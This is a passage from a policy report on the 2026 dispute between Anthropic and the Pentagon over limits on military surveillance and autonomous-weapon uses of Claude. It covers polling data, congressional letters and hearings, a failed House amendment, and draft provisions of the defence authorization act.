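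In EMI's poll, 31% supported AI firms working with the government on national security technology, 32% opposed it and 37% did neither. This does not contradict the plurality that sided with companies in other polls, because EMI asked whether companies should do defence work at all. Anthropic did such work and wanted to continue, so people who admired its refusal could have answered either way.

ITIF's poll, which put all the questions to one sample, shows most clearly that more people support limits on how AI is used than oppose punishing a company for imposing them. Of all adults, 79% wanted a human to make the final decision to kill, 53% would let companies restrict their AI, and 45% opposed using emergency laws against a company that did. The figures were 81%, 43% and 29% for Republicans, and 81%, 58% and 57% for Democrats. Democrats who accepted a company's right to refuse therefore seem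 to have opposed compulsion as well, while many Republicans who accepted that right did not. The drop is smaller when measured from views on mass surveillance, which only 54% called too dangerous.

Of people who knew of the dispute, 50% called the penalty government overreach that sets a dangerous precedent, and 35% called it necessary. ITIF's summary also gives figures of 47% and 29% for these views, without saying which respondents they cover. They may cover all adults, in which case less informed people were mainly less certain. Republicans who knew of the dispute were almost evenly divided, with 16% unsure. They were much more willing to support using emergency laws, which would have kept Claude available to the military, than to endorse a penalty. It is therefore not clear that Republican voters preferred the Pentagon's designation to use of the Defense Production Act.

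Americans for Responsible Innovation asked most directly what the government should do to a company that refuses to allow mass surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. Only 12% would require the company to allow those uses, and 16% would ban it from doing business in the United States. Another 41% wanted the government to negotiate limits or safeguards, and 31% were unsure. The low support for coercion is good news for Anthropic. But the ban in the poll was harsher than anything the government did, and people who chose negotiation may have wanted the company to make concessions too. The poll also left out the one response that both sides accepted, which was to end the contract and buy from another company.

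### Which of the two limits has stronger backing?

The surveillance limit has more public support than the weapons limit when the government tries to override it. Data for Progress asked almost the same question about each, and 66% opposed compelled access for analysing citizens' personal data, compared with 53% for military operations. Republicans opposed compulsion by 12 points for citizens' data but favoured it by 19 points for military operations. The weapons limit can look more popular when people judge only the uses of AI. More of ITIF's respondents insisted on a human decision to kill than called mass surveillance too dangerous.

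This is the best direct comparison, but the two questions differed in more than topic. The military question began with the Pentagon's argument that it needs unrestricted AI to keep its advantage over China and Russia, and it covered all military operations, most of which Anthropic was willing to support. The surveillance question mentioned national security threats but no foreign rival, and it listed location tracking, web browsing and phone records. These differences may explain some of the gap. Still, both questions gave the government's reason before the companies' objection, and the difference among Republicans is large enough to take seriously.

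The same survey covered government purchases of personal data, the issue that most worried Amodei. Congress was then considering whether to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows some surveillance without a warrant. Only 12% of likely voters wanted to renew it unchanged. Another 37% would renew it only with restrictions on the government buying personal data, and 37% would not renew it at all. Among Republicans, 17% wanted to renew it unchanged and 41% wanted the restrictions. ITIF found that 70% of adults, with hardly any difference between the parties, thought using AI to monitor Americans without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches.

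This support depends heavily on people imagining themselves or other Americans as the targets. When Quinnipiac asked instead about the military using AI "in surveillance for security purposes", the public split almost evenly, with 45% in favour and 44% opposed. Republicans were in favour by 61% to 23%. The question didn't specify that the targets were Americans or that the surveillance was indiscriminate. Most people also don't object to all surveillance at home. In ITIF's poll, 46% chose to allow AI surveillance of specific targets with a court's permission. An administration will get a better response if it talks about terrorists and foreign agents than if it admits to assembling files on everybody.

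Concern about privacy, at least, seems likely to last. In June and July 2026, 69% of the adults interviewed for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and only 6% expected it to help. Most Democrats (74%) and Republicans (65%) expected harm. More people expected harm in this area than in any of the 12 others, although Annenberg asked about some of those a few months earlier. People who already expect this harm would need less persuasion that the surveillance limit in Anthropic's contract protects them, but they were not judging that contract in the survey.

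The surveillance limit probably has firmer public support against government coercion than the weapons limit. Many Republicans will defend it against the government, but most Republicans would let the government override a company on military operations. The argument that America's enemies will not restrain themselves is also less effective against the surveillance limit than against the weapons limit.

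### What happens when rivals build the weapons first

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, tested this argument in a survey of 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 48% opposed and 39% supported the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons. When the question supposed that other countries had developed them first, 53% were in favour and 32% opposed. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, so for many people this was more than reluctant acceptance. Axios also says that American defence officials describe the AI race with China in much the same terms as that question.

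In 2015, survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans' support for autonomous weapons depended on how the weapons were described, though earlier polls had suggested that Americans simply opposed them. The experiments gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions of the same weapon, so any difference in their answers came from the description. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of such research, 41% supported the weapons when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives, compared with 61% when they were described as protecting American soldiers and working better. Support also rose when people read that other countries or violent groups were developing such weapons.

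Newer research suggests why so much opposition gives way. According to *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found that some people reject autonomous weapons on moral principle, while others object because they expect bad results. People in the second group can change their minds if the weapons work or an enemy has them. This is awkward for Anthropic because Amodei's main objection was about reliability. Supporters convinced by that argument in February 2026 have less reason to support the limit as the models improve.

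In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a scale from one to seven. The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The autonomous system scored lowest in every country, but this does not necessarily mean that respondents wanted to forbid it. Its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain, where it was 3.89. An offensive system would probably have scored worse, since the question described a defensive one.

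The survey also found that people who expected AI to benefit society were much more likely to accept its military uses, and people who favoured military force were somewhat more likely. Whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with their views of the six uses taken together. That objection did predict opposition to the autonomous weapon, but only about a quarter as strongly as belief in AI's benefits predicted support. To the researchers' surprise, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more willing to let the military use it. They may think something so powerful should not belong only to the enemy, though a single survey cannot establish that. If they do, warnings about dangerous AI could weaken public support for a limit on weapons.

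Foreign competition does not always persuade the public to drop limits on AI, though. In ITIF's poll, 71% agreed that the United States should research AI-controlled weapons to defend itself against enemies who might use them, even if it chose not to deploy them. Anthropic had offered to help with research to make AI reliable enough for such weapons, so the public's preferred policy was close to the company's. The Data for Progress question mentioned China and Russia, and a majority still rejected compulsion. The poll in Jones's *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (2026) had a similar result, but a coalition of artists who want protection from AI paid for it. CISSM's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that University of Maryland researchers found a bipartisan majority for an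 international treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons in August 2025, about six months before Anthropic's refusal. A treaty would also bind rivals, which may be why people who dislike falling behind can support one.

Wanting the weapons is also different from wanting to force Anthropic to help build them. The government had other suppliers, and someone in Gallup's 53% could easily think the Pentagon should buy from one of them. The rivalry argument is more dangerous to a company when officials can plausibly claim that no other company's model is good enough.

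### War and party loyalty

The March polls took place while the United States was fighting an unpopular war with Iran. The war might have made people more willing to give the military what it wanted, but in the YouGov survey that asked about AI companies, 52% disapproved of Trump's handling of Iran and 39% approved. People were also divided on whether military AI would protect them. 22% thought it would make the country safer, 25% thought it would make the country less safe, and 38% were unsure. By late July, YouGov found that 60% of Americans, but only 28% of Republicans, thought the country was spending too much on the war.

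A concrete military success may change more minds than the war as a whole. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 adults recorded spoken answers to open questions between 23 March and 3 April. When told about Anthropic's refusal and asked about AI in war, they mostly opposed its use, and members of both parties praised the company. In response to another question, which described how AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, including 1,000 in the first 24 hours, more people supported the use than opposed it. That question presented the speed as an achievement and did not ask about weapons that fire on their own, so someone could approve and still support Anthropic's limits. Some objectors mentioned the bombing of a girls' school.

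Party loyalty seems to matter more than the war. On 25 February, before Trump intervened publicly, 43% of Republicans told ITIF's pollster that AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. In YouGov's survey less than two weeks later, after he ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, 24% of Republicans supported companies' right to restrict military use. When Change Research named both Anthropic and Hegseth, only 14% of Republicans sided with the company. Among Democrats, support for the companies rose across the three polls, from 58% to 64% to 78%.

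We would expect this pattern if people were taking cues from their leaders. It doesn't prove that they were, because the questions also differed and nobody randomly assigned which people heard Hegseth's name. Change Research wrote that support for Anthropic's position "holds across party lines, though the degree varies", but Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14% on that question. Independents sided with Anthropic by 60% to 17%, and military families did so by 44% to 35%.

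Christenson and Kriner's experiments on congressional criticism suggest that if Republican voters were following Trump and Hegseth, other Republicans might be able to change some of those voters' minds. A Republican senator who attacked the surveillance of Americans would already have support from the 52% of Republicans who opposed compelled access to AI for that purpose. A senator who defended Anthropic's right to restrict the use of its AI in weapons would have many more Republicans to persuade.

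### How much do people know or care?

Most people had barely heard of the dispute when pollsters first asked about it. In ITIF's poll, 56% had heard "not much" or "nothing at all", and only 12% had heard a lot. The poll was taken before the designation made bigger news, so awareness may well have risen since. Some people were also unsure about the government's powers, with 30% having no view on supply chain risk designations, compared with 20% on emergency laws. A month later, Slingshot found that most people knew too little about individual AI companies to tell them apart.

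Pollsters therefore had to explain the dispute before asking people to judge it. Their results mostly describe what Americans think after hearing a couple of sentences about each side, rather than what they think unprompted. In the model from the previous section, this makes the polls better evidence about A, the political damage if the matter becomes salient, than about s, the chance that it does. Evidence about A is still useful, because a politician who wonders how a rival could use the story at the next election needs to know how voters would react to hearing it.

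Even people who strongly disapproved of punishing Anthropic could have voted for or against the president's party for several reasons that mattered more to them. When YouGov asked its March respondents to choose their most important issue from a list that did not include AI, 23% chose prices, 15% jobs and the economy, 6% national security and 5% civil liberties.

Opinions about AI are moderately stable but can shift quickly. Annenberg interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. On AI's expected effect on the country, the correlation between people's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Average opinion on that question hardly changed, but opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Views of a contract dispute that few people follow could be at least as changeable,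 and could move in the company's favour or against it.

Later polls show that people still want human control of AI, but not whether they would still side with Anthropic. In July, 73% told YouGov that they did not trust AI to make ethical decisions. In October, an Associated Press-NORC poll found that eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). These results are consistent with the case against autonomous weapons, but they do not show whether people would accept the consequences of a company refusing to supply the military.

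Low public trust is another reason for AI companies to be cautious about their popularity. Quinnipiac University reported in September 2026 that only 24% of Americans had a lot of or some trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 74% had little or none. ITIF had found that 14% trusted AI companies most to make decisions about AI, the same share as chose the military. More people, 22%, chose an independent scientific or ethics board, and 25% did not know whom to trust. Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 60% had little or no trust in the federal government to use AI surveillance without abusing it. Many people therefore probably sided with Anthropic because they distrusted the government, not because they wanted a company to make the rules. Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" could appeal to the same people. Among those who rejected all of Change Research's options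 for who should decide, many said Congress should.

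## Has Congress shielded companies that refuse?

In the months after Anthropic's refusal, members of Congress criticised the Pentagon in interviews, wrote letters and questioned officials at hearings. None of this obliged the government to do anything. On 4 March 2026, Democrats forced a House committee vote on protecting companies that refuse, and lost by 25 to 16.

Republicans controlled both chambers throughout 2026, so they chaired the committees and decided which bills got a vote. A company in Anthropic's position needed some Republican support, but very few Republicans spoke up for Anthropic.

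### What members said

Before the Friday deadline, at least one Republican senator, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, objected to the Pentagon's behavior. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* quotes him asking why the two sides were arguing in public instead of in a boardroom. He also thought Congress should weigh in on any tool capable of mass surveillance. Tillis had already announced he would not run again, so he had less to fear from Trump's supporters than most of his colleagues did.

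Democrats were more direct. Gary Peters of Michigan said the administration was trying to break a contract it had signed, and Mark Kelly of Arizona accused the Pentagon of strong-arming Anthropic into helping it spy on citizens. Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, told Chalfant for *AI at the Pentagon* (2026) that the company's limits were "common sense". Axios' *Congress urged to probe Pentagon-Anthropic clash* (2026) reports that Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he was "deeply disturbed" and pointed out that most Americans oppose unsupervised autonomous weapons.

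The Republicans closest to the Pentagon's position talked about the military's need for AI and said little about the threats. Roger Wicker, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, expected a settlement and said that if there wasn't one, "there are other sources". Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told Chalfant that AI would improve the armed forces much as the internet had improved life generally. Neither argument requires punishing a supplier, and Wicker's point about other sources suggests that the Pentagon had no need to.

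Most Republicans avoided taking a side after Hegseth acted. Those interviewed for NOTUS's *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down* neither defended nor opposed the designation. Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said he wanted every American AI company, including Anthropic, "in our toolbox". Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a member of the Armed Services Committee, declined to comment because he had not yet been fully briefed. Such reluctance can be a small sign that a decision is politically damaging, since loyal members would normally defend a popular decision by their own administration. But it puts little pressure on a president.

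Rounds did join Warner on 11 March in proposing a national commission on AI policy (Rundle, 2026, *Senators Propose Federal AI Commission Days After Anthropic Ban*). Warner compared it to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission of 2019. By 2024, that commission's successor group counted more than three-quarters of the commission's 82 recommendations as adopted or under way. A commission like that can shape laws over several years, but it could do nothing about a designation that was already driving customers away from Anthropic.

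Both sides of the dispute appealed to Congress's authority to make the rules, but they disagreed about what should happen until it does. Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said the department would not let a company dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, told Axios that the fight was happening because Congress had set no clear limits on AI in lethal weapons. In Michael's view, the elected government may decide anything Congress has not forbidden. That is a respectable view of democracy when legislators have considered a question and left it open, but it is less persuasive when they have hardly considered it. King thought Congress was doing nothing because the subject's complexity had "stymied"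 it.

### Letters and the answers to them

A letter from a member of Congress can embarrass an official or put a question on the record, but the recipient can ignore it unless a committee is ready to back it with a subpoena.

The first letters went out before the designation. On 26 February Common Cause (2026), a group that campaigns for accountable government, joined others in asking congressional committees to summon Hegseth and to request documents from the Pentagon and four AI companies. The next day Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, wrote to Hegseth that the ultimatum would set a "dangerous precedent" and sidestep congressional oversight (Office of Rep. Whitesides, 2026). Senators Ed Markey and Chris Van Hollen, also Democrats, called the threats an "extraordinary and deeply alarming abuse of government power" and urged the Pentagon to negotiate in good faith with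 all its AI suppliers (Office of Sen. Markey). After the designation, Markey called for immediate congressional action to reverse it.

Hegseth also wrote to Congress, as Section 3252 requires. In early March he told lawmakers that the designation was "necessary to protect our national security", according to correspondence obtained by Bloomberg Government and reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The statute does not require lawmakers to agree, and they would have to pass a law to overturn a designation themselves. On 5 March a group of people from business, technology and national security sent a letter asking the leaders of both armed services committees to object to the use of Section 3252 against an American company. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, published the letter in *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s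 Attack on Anthropic* (2026), so outside Congress the objection was not confined to Democrats.

Later in March, Democratic senators turned to the companies that had accepted the Pentagon's terms. On 23 March, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts opened an investigation into the designation and OpenAI's new contract, announced in *Warren Opens Investigation into Pentagon’s Designation of Anthropic As National Security Risk* (Office of Sen. Warren, 2026). Two days later, Warner and five other Democrats wrote to xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft. They asked each company nine questions and requested answers by 3 April, according to *Warner Leads Colleagues in Pressing for Answers on AI Companies’ Engagements* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026).

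The senators used several of the questions to test whether these companies had any protection resembling Anthropic's two limits. They asked whether anyone had trained or tested the models for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, or for bulk surveillance of Americans. They asked whether each contract required a human to supervise autonomous strikes and what enforceable terms ruled out illegal surveillance. They also asked when a company would go along with an unlawful use, and whether its contract stopped it from telling Congress about one. That last question matters for oversight because Claude and its rivals run on classified networks, where a supplier's engineers may be the only people outside the Pentagon who could notice misuse.

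The letter also answers Michael's argument about democracy. The six senators accepted that final responsibility for binding rules "rests with Congress", but thought it reasonable for companies to impose safeguards until Congress acts. They described themselves as among Congress's most vocal supporters of modernising national security technology.

The senators could not compel anyone to reply, and the Pentagon told Warren little. On 1 May it announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified systems. In a follow-up letter in July, Warren complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" (Office of Sen. Warren, 2026). Anthropic's first practical relief came from a judge, who blocked the Section 3252 designation the day after Warner's group sent its letters. In *Warner Welcomes Court Pausing Hegseth's Designation of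 Anthropic* (Office of Sen. Warner, 2026), Warner thanked the technology workers, companies and retired military leaders who had spoken out.

### Questions at hearings

Officials at a hearing have to face questions, though they may answer them poorly. Hegseth testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April, though the hearing was about the coming year's defence budget (committee transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Budget Request*, 2026). Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, asked him about the dispute and whether he could guarantee that a human would be involved in any AI-assisted targeting decision. Hegseth instead focused on Amodei, calling him an "ideological lunatic", according to The Verge's *Pete Hegseth goes out of his way to call Anthropic CEO*.

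At a subcommittee hearing on 19 May, Kelly asked Michael why, if Claude really posed a risk of sabotage, American troops were still using it in the war with Iran. Michael replied that the Pentagon had frozen the software and blocked Anthropic from updating it, so the company could not change anything during a battle (*In SASC Hearing, Kelly Points Out Contradiction in Pentagon’s Decision*, Office of Sen. Kelly).

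This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a hostile update but, as Kelly pointed out, it implies that the frozen version was safe enough to use in combat. Michael then gave different reasons. He said that Anthropic's terms of service ruled out managing battles, intercepting drones and developing weapons, and that these restrictions might be built into the model. He also said that Anthropic had looked like an unreliable partner when it asked whether the military had used Claude inappropriately in the Maduro raid. These are reasons to find another supplier, but it is much harder to see how asking a question amounts to the sabotage or subversion that Section 3252 describes.

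Michael also told Kelly that every other major AI company had agreed to allow all lawful uses, which suggested to him that the terms were reasonable. Kelly asked how many had agreed after Anthropic's punishment. "They were all after," Michael said, because Anthropic had been the only provider when the current leadership arrived. He denied that the others had been frightened into agreeing, then conceded that OpenAI might have seen an opportunity. Big companies with their own lawyers may well have found the terms acceptable on their merits, but they made that decision knowing that Anthropic had refused and been punished.

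Joni Ernst, the Iowa Republican who chaired the hearing, gave Michael extra time to respond. She was the only Republican among the seven members listed as present in the official transcript (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The hearing was a weak sign that Congress might legislate, because the senators who pressed Michael were in the minority and could not bring a bill to a vote.

### The amendment that failed

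The most forceful attempt to protect Anthropic came from Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley. On 2 March he said he would propose an amendment to the Defense Production Act forbidding agencies to retaliate against "vendors and developers of high-risk technologies" (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute*, 2026). The House Financial Services Committee, which oversees the act, was due to consider a bill to renew it two days later, which gave him a convenient place to attach the amendment. Axios reported that Senate Democrats were also preparing a response (*Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight*, 2026).

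According to Nextgov's *House amendment responding to Pentagon-Anthropic conflict fails committee vote* (2026), the amendment would have barred agencies from blacklisting a company for refusing to deploy high-risk technology where it could harm US citizens. Mass surveillance of Americans clearly fits that description. It is less clear that autonomous weapons used abroad do, although Amodei had argued that unreliable ones would endanger American soldiers.

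In the speech printed in *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), Liccardo said that the government had every right to ignore Anthropic's advice or choose another supplier, and that he objected only to its punishing the company. He argued that the Pentagon's promise to follow the law meant little because "there is no law" on these uses of AI. He reminded the committee that in 1952 the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. He also cited a Gallup survey in which 79% of Republicans and 89% of Democrats wanted rules for AI safety even if they slowed progress.

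Liccardo was wrong to say the Pentagon had invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, since Hegseth had only threatened to. The Gallup poll, like the one the Atlantic Council relied on, covered only safety rules in general, not the punishment of military suppliers.

Two Republicans gave reasons for voting no. Warren Davidson of Ohio, the sponsor of the renewal bill, thought the amendment was "out of place" in a law that usually has support from both parties. He said Congress had not yet worked out its approach to AI and should not jam one into this bill. French Hill of Arkansas, the committee's chairman, said the act was about managing scarcity and warned against "undercutting all government authority". He also said that defence purchasing will always involve uses that somebody dislikes, and that this does not make the government's conduct punitive.

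Davidson had a point about the choice of bill, since the Pentagon was acting against Anthropic under two procurement statutes, not the Defense Production Act. Hill's last argument is weaker as a reply to Liccardo, who had accepted the government's right to buy elsewhere. But it does raise a real problem with banning retaliation, because somebody would have to judge officials' motives, and any supplier that lost a contract after a disagreement could claim to be a victim.

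The committee rejected the amendment by 25 votes to 16, according to its record, reproduced in POPVOX's *Markup of Various Measures* (2026). Liccardo's office and Nextgov both describe the vote as following party lines. On the same day the committee rejected three other Democratic amendments by the same count, two of them to an unrelated bill on access to capital, so the result probably reflects how the committee usually votes more than what Republicans thought of Anthropic. Evidence of public support did not win over any Republicans. Democrats did not make the amendment a condition of their support for the renewal bill, which the committee then approved by 41 votes to none.

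Even if the committee had approved the amendment, the House and Senate would still have had to pass it, and Trump would have had to sign into law a rebuke of his own order from the week before.

### A narrower Defense Production Act

The bill the committee approved would limit one of the powers Hegseth had threatened to use. Under current law, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential before making companies prioritize government contracts for it. Under the bill, he would also have to be responding to a national emergency he has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that this could restrict the use of the power. Liccardo praised the change in the same speech.

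The bill would give a company like Anthropic modest protection. Presidents declare national emergencies themselves, and many declarations stay in force for years. But Trump would at least have had to connect an order to a particular emergency, and a court could have examined that connection. The bill would also leave Sections 3252 and 4713 unchanged, so it would not prevent another designation.

Republicans had refused to restrain presidential power in an amendment about Trump's dispute with one company, but they were willing to do so in this general rewrite of the act, which had sponsors from both parties. A developer that wants legal protection may do better with dull, general limits on emergency powers than with a bill that members associate with its own case. Even general limits move slowly, though. The committee formally sent the *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* to the House on 15 April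 (U.S. Congress, 2026). In June Davidson tried to attach it to the yearly defence authorization act with his *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026). By mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, proposed a different limit on coercion for the same defence act. Her *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Lofgren, 2026) would bar the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from requiring or even requesting that a company alter a product so that agencies could spy on its users. This would help a company that refused to build a back door. It would not have covered Anthropic's surveillance limit, which was about using Claude to analyse records of people who may never have used it.

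### New powers over developers

Congress also creates the powers that the government uses against companies. It wrote the two designation statutes and the Defense Production Act, and the bill that would narrow the act would also extend it by five years.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals in Congress to regulate the most advanced AI. None had become law by then. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest towards directing developers' work, because it would place government evaluators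 inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Officials could use a power meant to stop dangerous models to make a company supply the army. An administration angry about a military contract could find reasons to delay a company's next model, and most developers would lose far more money from a long delay than from losing the Pentagon's business. The regulator would be part of a department whose head the president appoints and can dismiss. Legal conditions on the blocking power would help, but Section 3252 also came with conditions, and they did not deter Hegseth from using it.

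There is a case for such laws even if one distrusts the president. If advanced models are as dangerous as their makers say, a public authority should be able to stop a release, and rules passed by Congress address Hegseth's complaint about "unelected tech executives" better than a company's terms of service can. Congress could reduce the danger to companies that refuse military work by forbidding the regulator to consider a developer's dealings with the Pentagon. Liccardo's ban on retaliation would therefore be more valuable alongside one of these laws than it was in March.

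### What a Democratic majority can do

Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and expects hearings and subpoenas. The partisan motives that Kriner says discourage a majority from investigating its own president will then encourage investigation, because the president is from the other party.

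Committee chairs will be able to hold a hearing on the designation itself instead of fitting questions about it into a budget hearing. They can also subpoena the information that Warren and Warner requested. Officials may resist the subpoenas by claiming executive privilege, and the Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute anyone for contempt of Congress. The AI companies have no such privilege, so a committee may get the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI or Google sooner from the companies than from the Pentagon, subject to the rules on classified material.

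The majority has more leverage through spending bills. Congress can use one to forbid the Pentagon to spend any money enforcing a particular designation. Trump could veto the bill, but that would also reject the rest of the department's funding. The Senate can also refuse to confirm his nominees for senior Pentagon posts.

A law that protects companies from retaliation would be much harder to get. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. Trump will be president for the whole of the new Congress, so Democrats cannot wait for a friendlier president to sign the bill. They would need dozens of Republicans, and Liccardo could not find one. Attaching the protection to a large bill that Republicans want for other reasons would offer a better chance. The one veto Congress overrode in Trump's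 first term was of the defence authorization act for 2021.

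## Has Congress written the two limits into law?

The defence authorization act could protect AI companies in a second way. If Congress used it to forbid the Pentagon to use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, the ban would apply whichever company supplied the model. Anthropic would no longer need to refuse these uses, and the "any lawful use" term that its competitors accepted would exclude them.

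By late October 2026 Congress had not written the two limits into law. But in June, Republicans on the Senate Armed Services Committee agreed to put rules on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance into the defense authorization act for fiscal 2027. As drafted, the rules would probably forbid much of the surveillance Anthropic objected to, but they would still allow weapons that choose their own targets.

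### What the existing rules require

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is still its own Directive 3000.09, which sets a standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) quotes Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the requirement for human judgment as calling for human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. Under that reading, a commander who studies a stretch of coast, concludes that only enemy boats are there and sends in a drone has exercised judgment, even if the drone chooses which boats to sink. Anthropic's contract would not have allowed Claude to run that drone.

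The directive mostly controls who must approve a weapon. The undersecretary for policy, the undersecretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it before formal development starts. The weapon needs a second approval before the military uses it in operations, with the undersecretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. Emil Michael holds the research post, so one of the officials who review new autonomous weapons was also negotiating to remove Anthropic's limit on them.

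Any of these officials can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive the review because of an "urgent military need". That condition is presumably easier to meet in wartime.

Congress has not restricted the waiver, but it has required the Pentagon to report on it. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2025 ordered annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, including any that received a waiver. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in writing, within 30 days of granting a waiver, what the weapon is, why it needed the waiver and how long the waiver should last. The notice must be unclassified, although it can have a classified annex.

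Legislators can discuss an unclassified notice in public, so it could raise the kind of "fire alarm" that McCubbins and Schwartz describe. But the notice arrives after the decision, and the committees cannot veto the waiver. Basumallik and colleagues also found that the Pentagon does not have to send another notice if a waiver outlasts its expected end. They want Congress to require updates so that a waiver cannot continue for years without further notice.

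Other provisions on military AI in the fiscal 2026 act also create procedures. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing its AI models, including whether they comply with ethical principles. The framework is due in June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still in research are exempt. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have only a few users. A tool that a small intelligence unit uses to search Americans' records could easily fall below the threshold.

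Section 1535 creates a committee of senior officials to plan for more advanced AI, including safeguards that keep people making the appropriate decisions. The committee must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months. As of the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for setting it up.

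Pentagon officials said that existing policy already restricted fully autonomous weapons. They were right that a new weapon normally needs senior approval, but no statute stopped them from approving one. They could also change the policy, and in June Trump ordered Hegseth to update the directive within 90 days.

### The competing bills

Several members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced bills on military AI in the weeks before the Senate committee drafted its version of the defence act. Elissa Slotkin proposed the AI Guardrails Act. Adam Schiff had a separate proposal, and Mark Kelly worked on another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced hers on 2 June, and Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode Island followed on 8 June.

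The Coons–Reed bill largely became the committee's text, which also took in large parts of the Kelly–Subramanyam bill. Reed is the committee's senior Democrat, and Coons holds the same position on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon, so both were well placed to negotiate with Republicans. The committee finished its draft two days after Reed and Coons introduced their bill, which suggests that the parties had already settled much of the wording.

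The Arms Control Association identifies two ways the committee's text is weaker than rival proposals. Gillibrand wanted to ban the use of AI for nuclear targeting, but the committee banned AI only from the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". A model could therefore help choose which missile silos to aim at, as long as a person decided whether to fire. The text is also less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals. This second weakness matters more for Anthropic, because such details could determine whether a ban covers commercially purchased data.

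Republicans accepted the Coons–Reed language into the base text of the bill, so Democrats did not have to win a separate vote on it. Three months earlier, the House committee had rejected a ban on retaliating against companies. Republicans may have found it easier to support rules for the Pentagon's own conduct because such rules did not require anyone to say that Trump or Hegseth had mistreated Anthropic.

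It is hard to know how much of this the dispute caused. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes the connection in its headline and reports that the committee was looking to regulate for the first time. Basumallik and colleagues say Directive 3000.09 has arguably never had more attention. But Senator Ed Markey, two House Democrats and a House Republican, Ken Buck, had already proposed a ban on AI nuclear launches in 2023.

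### What the Senate committee adopted

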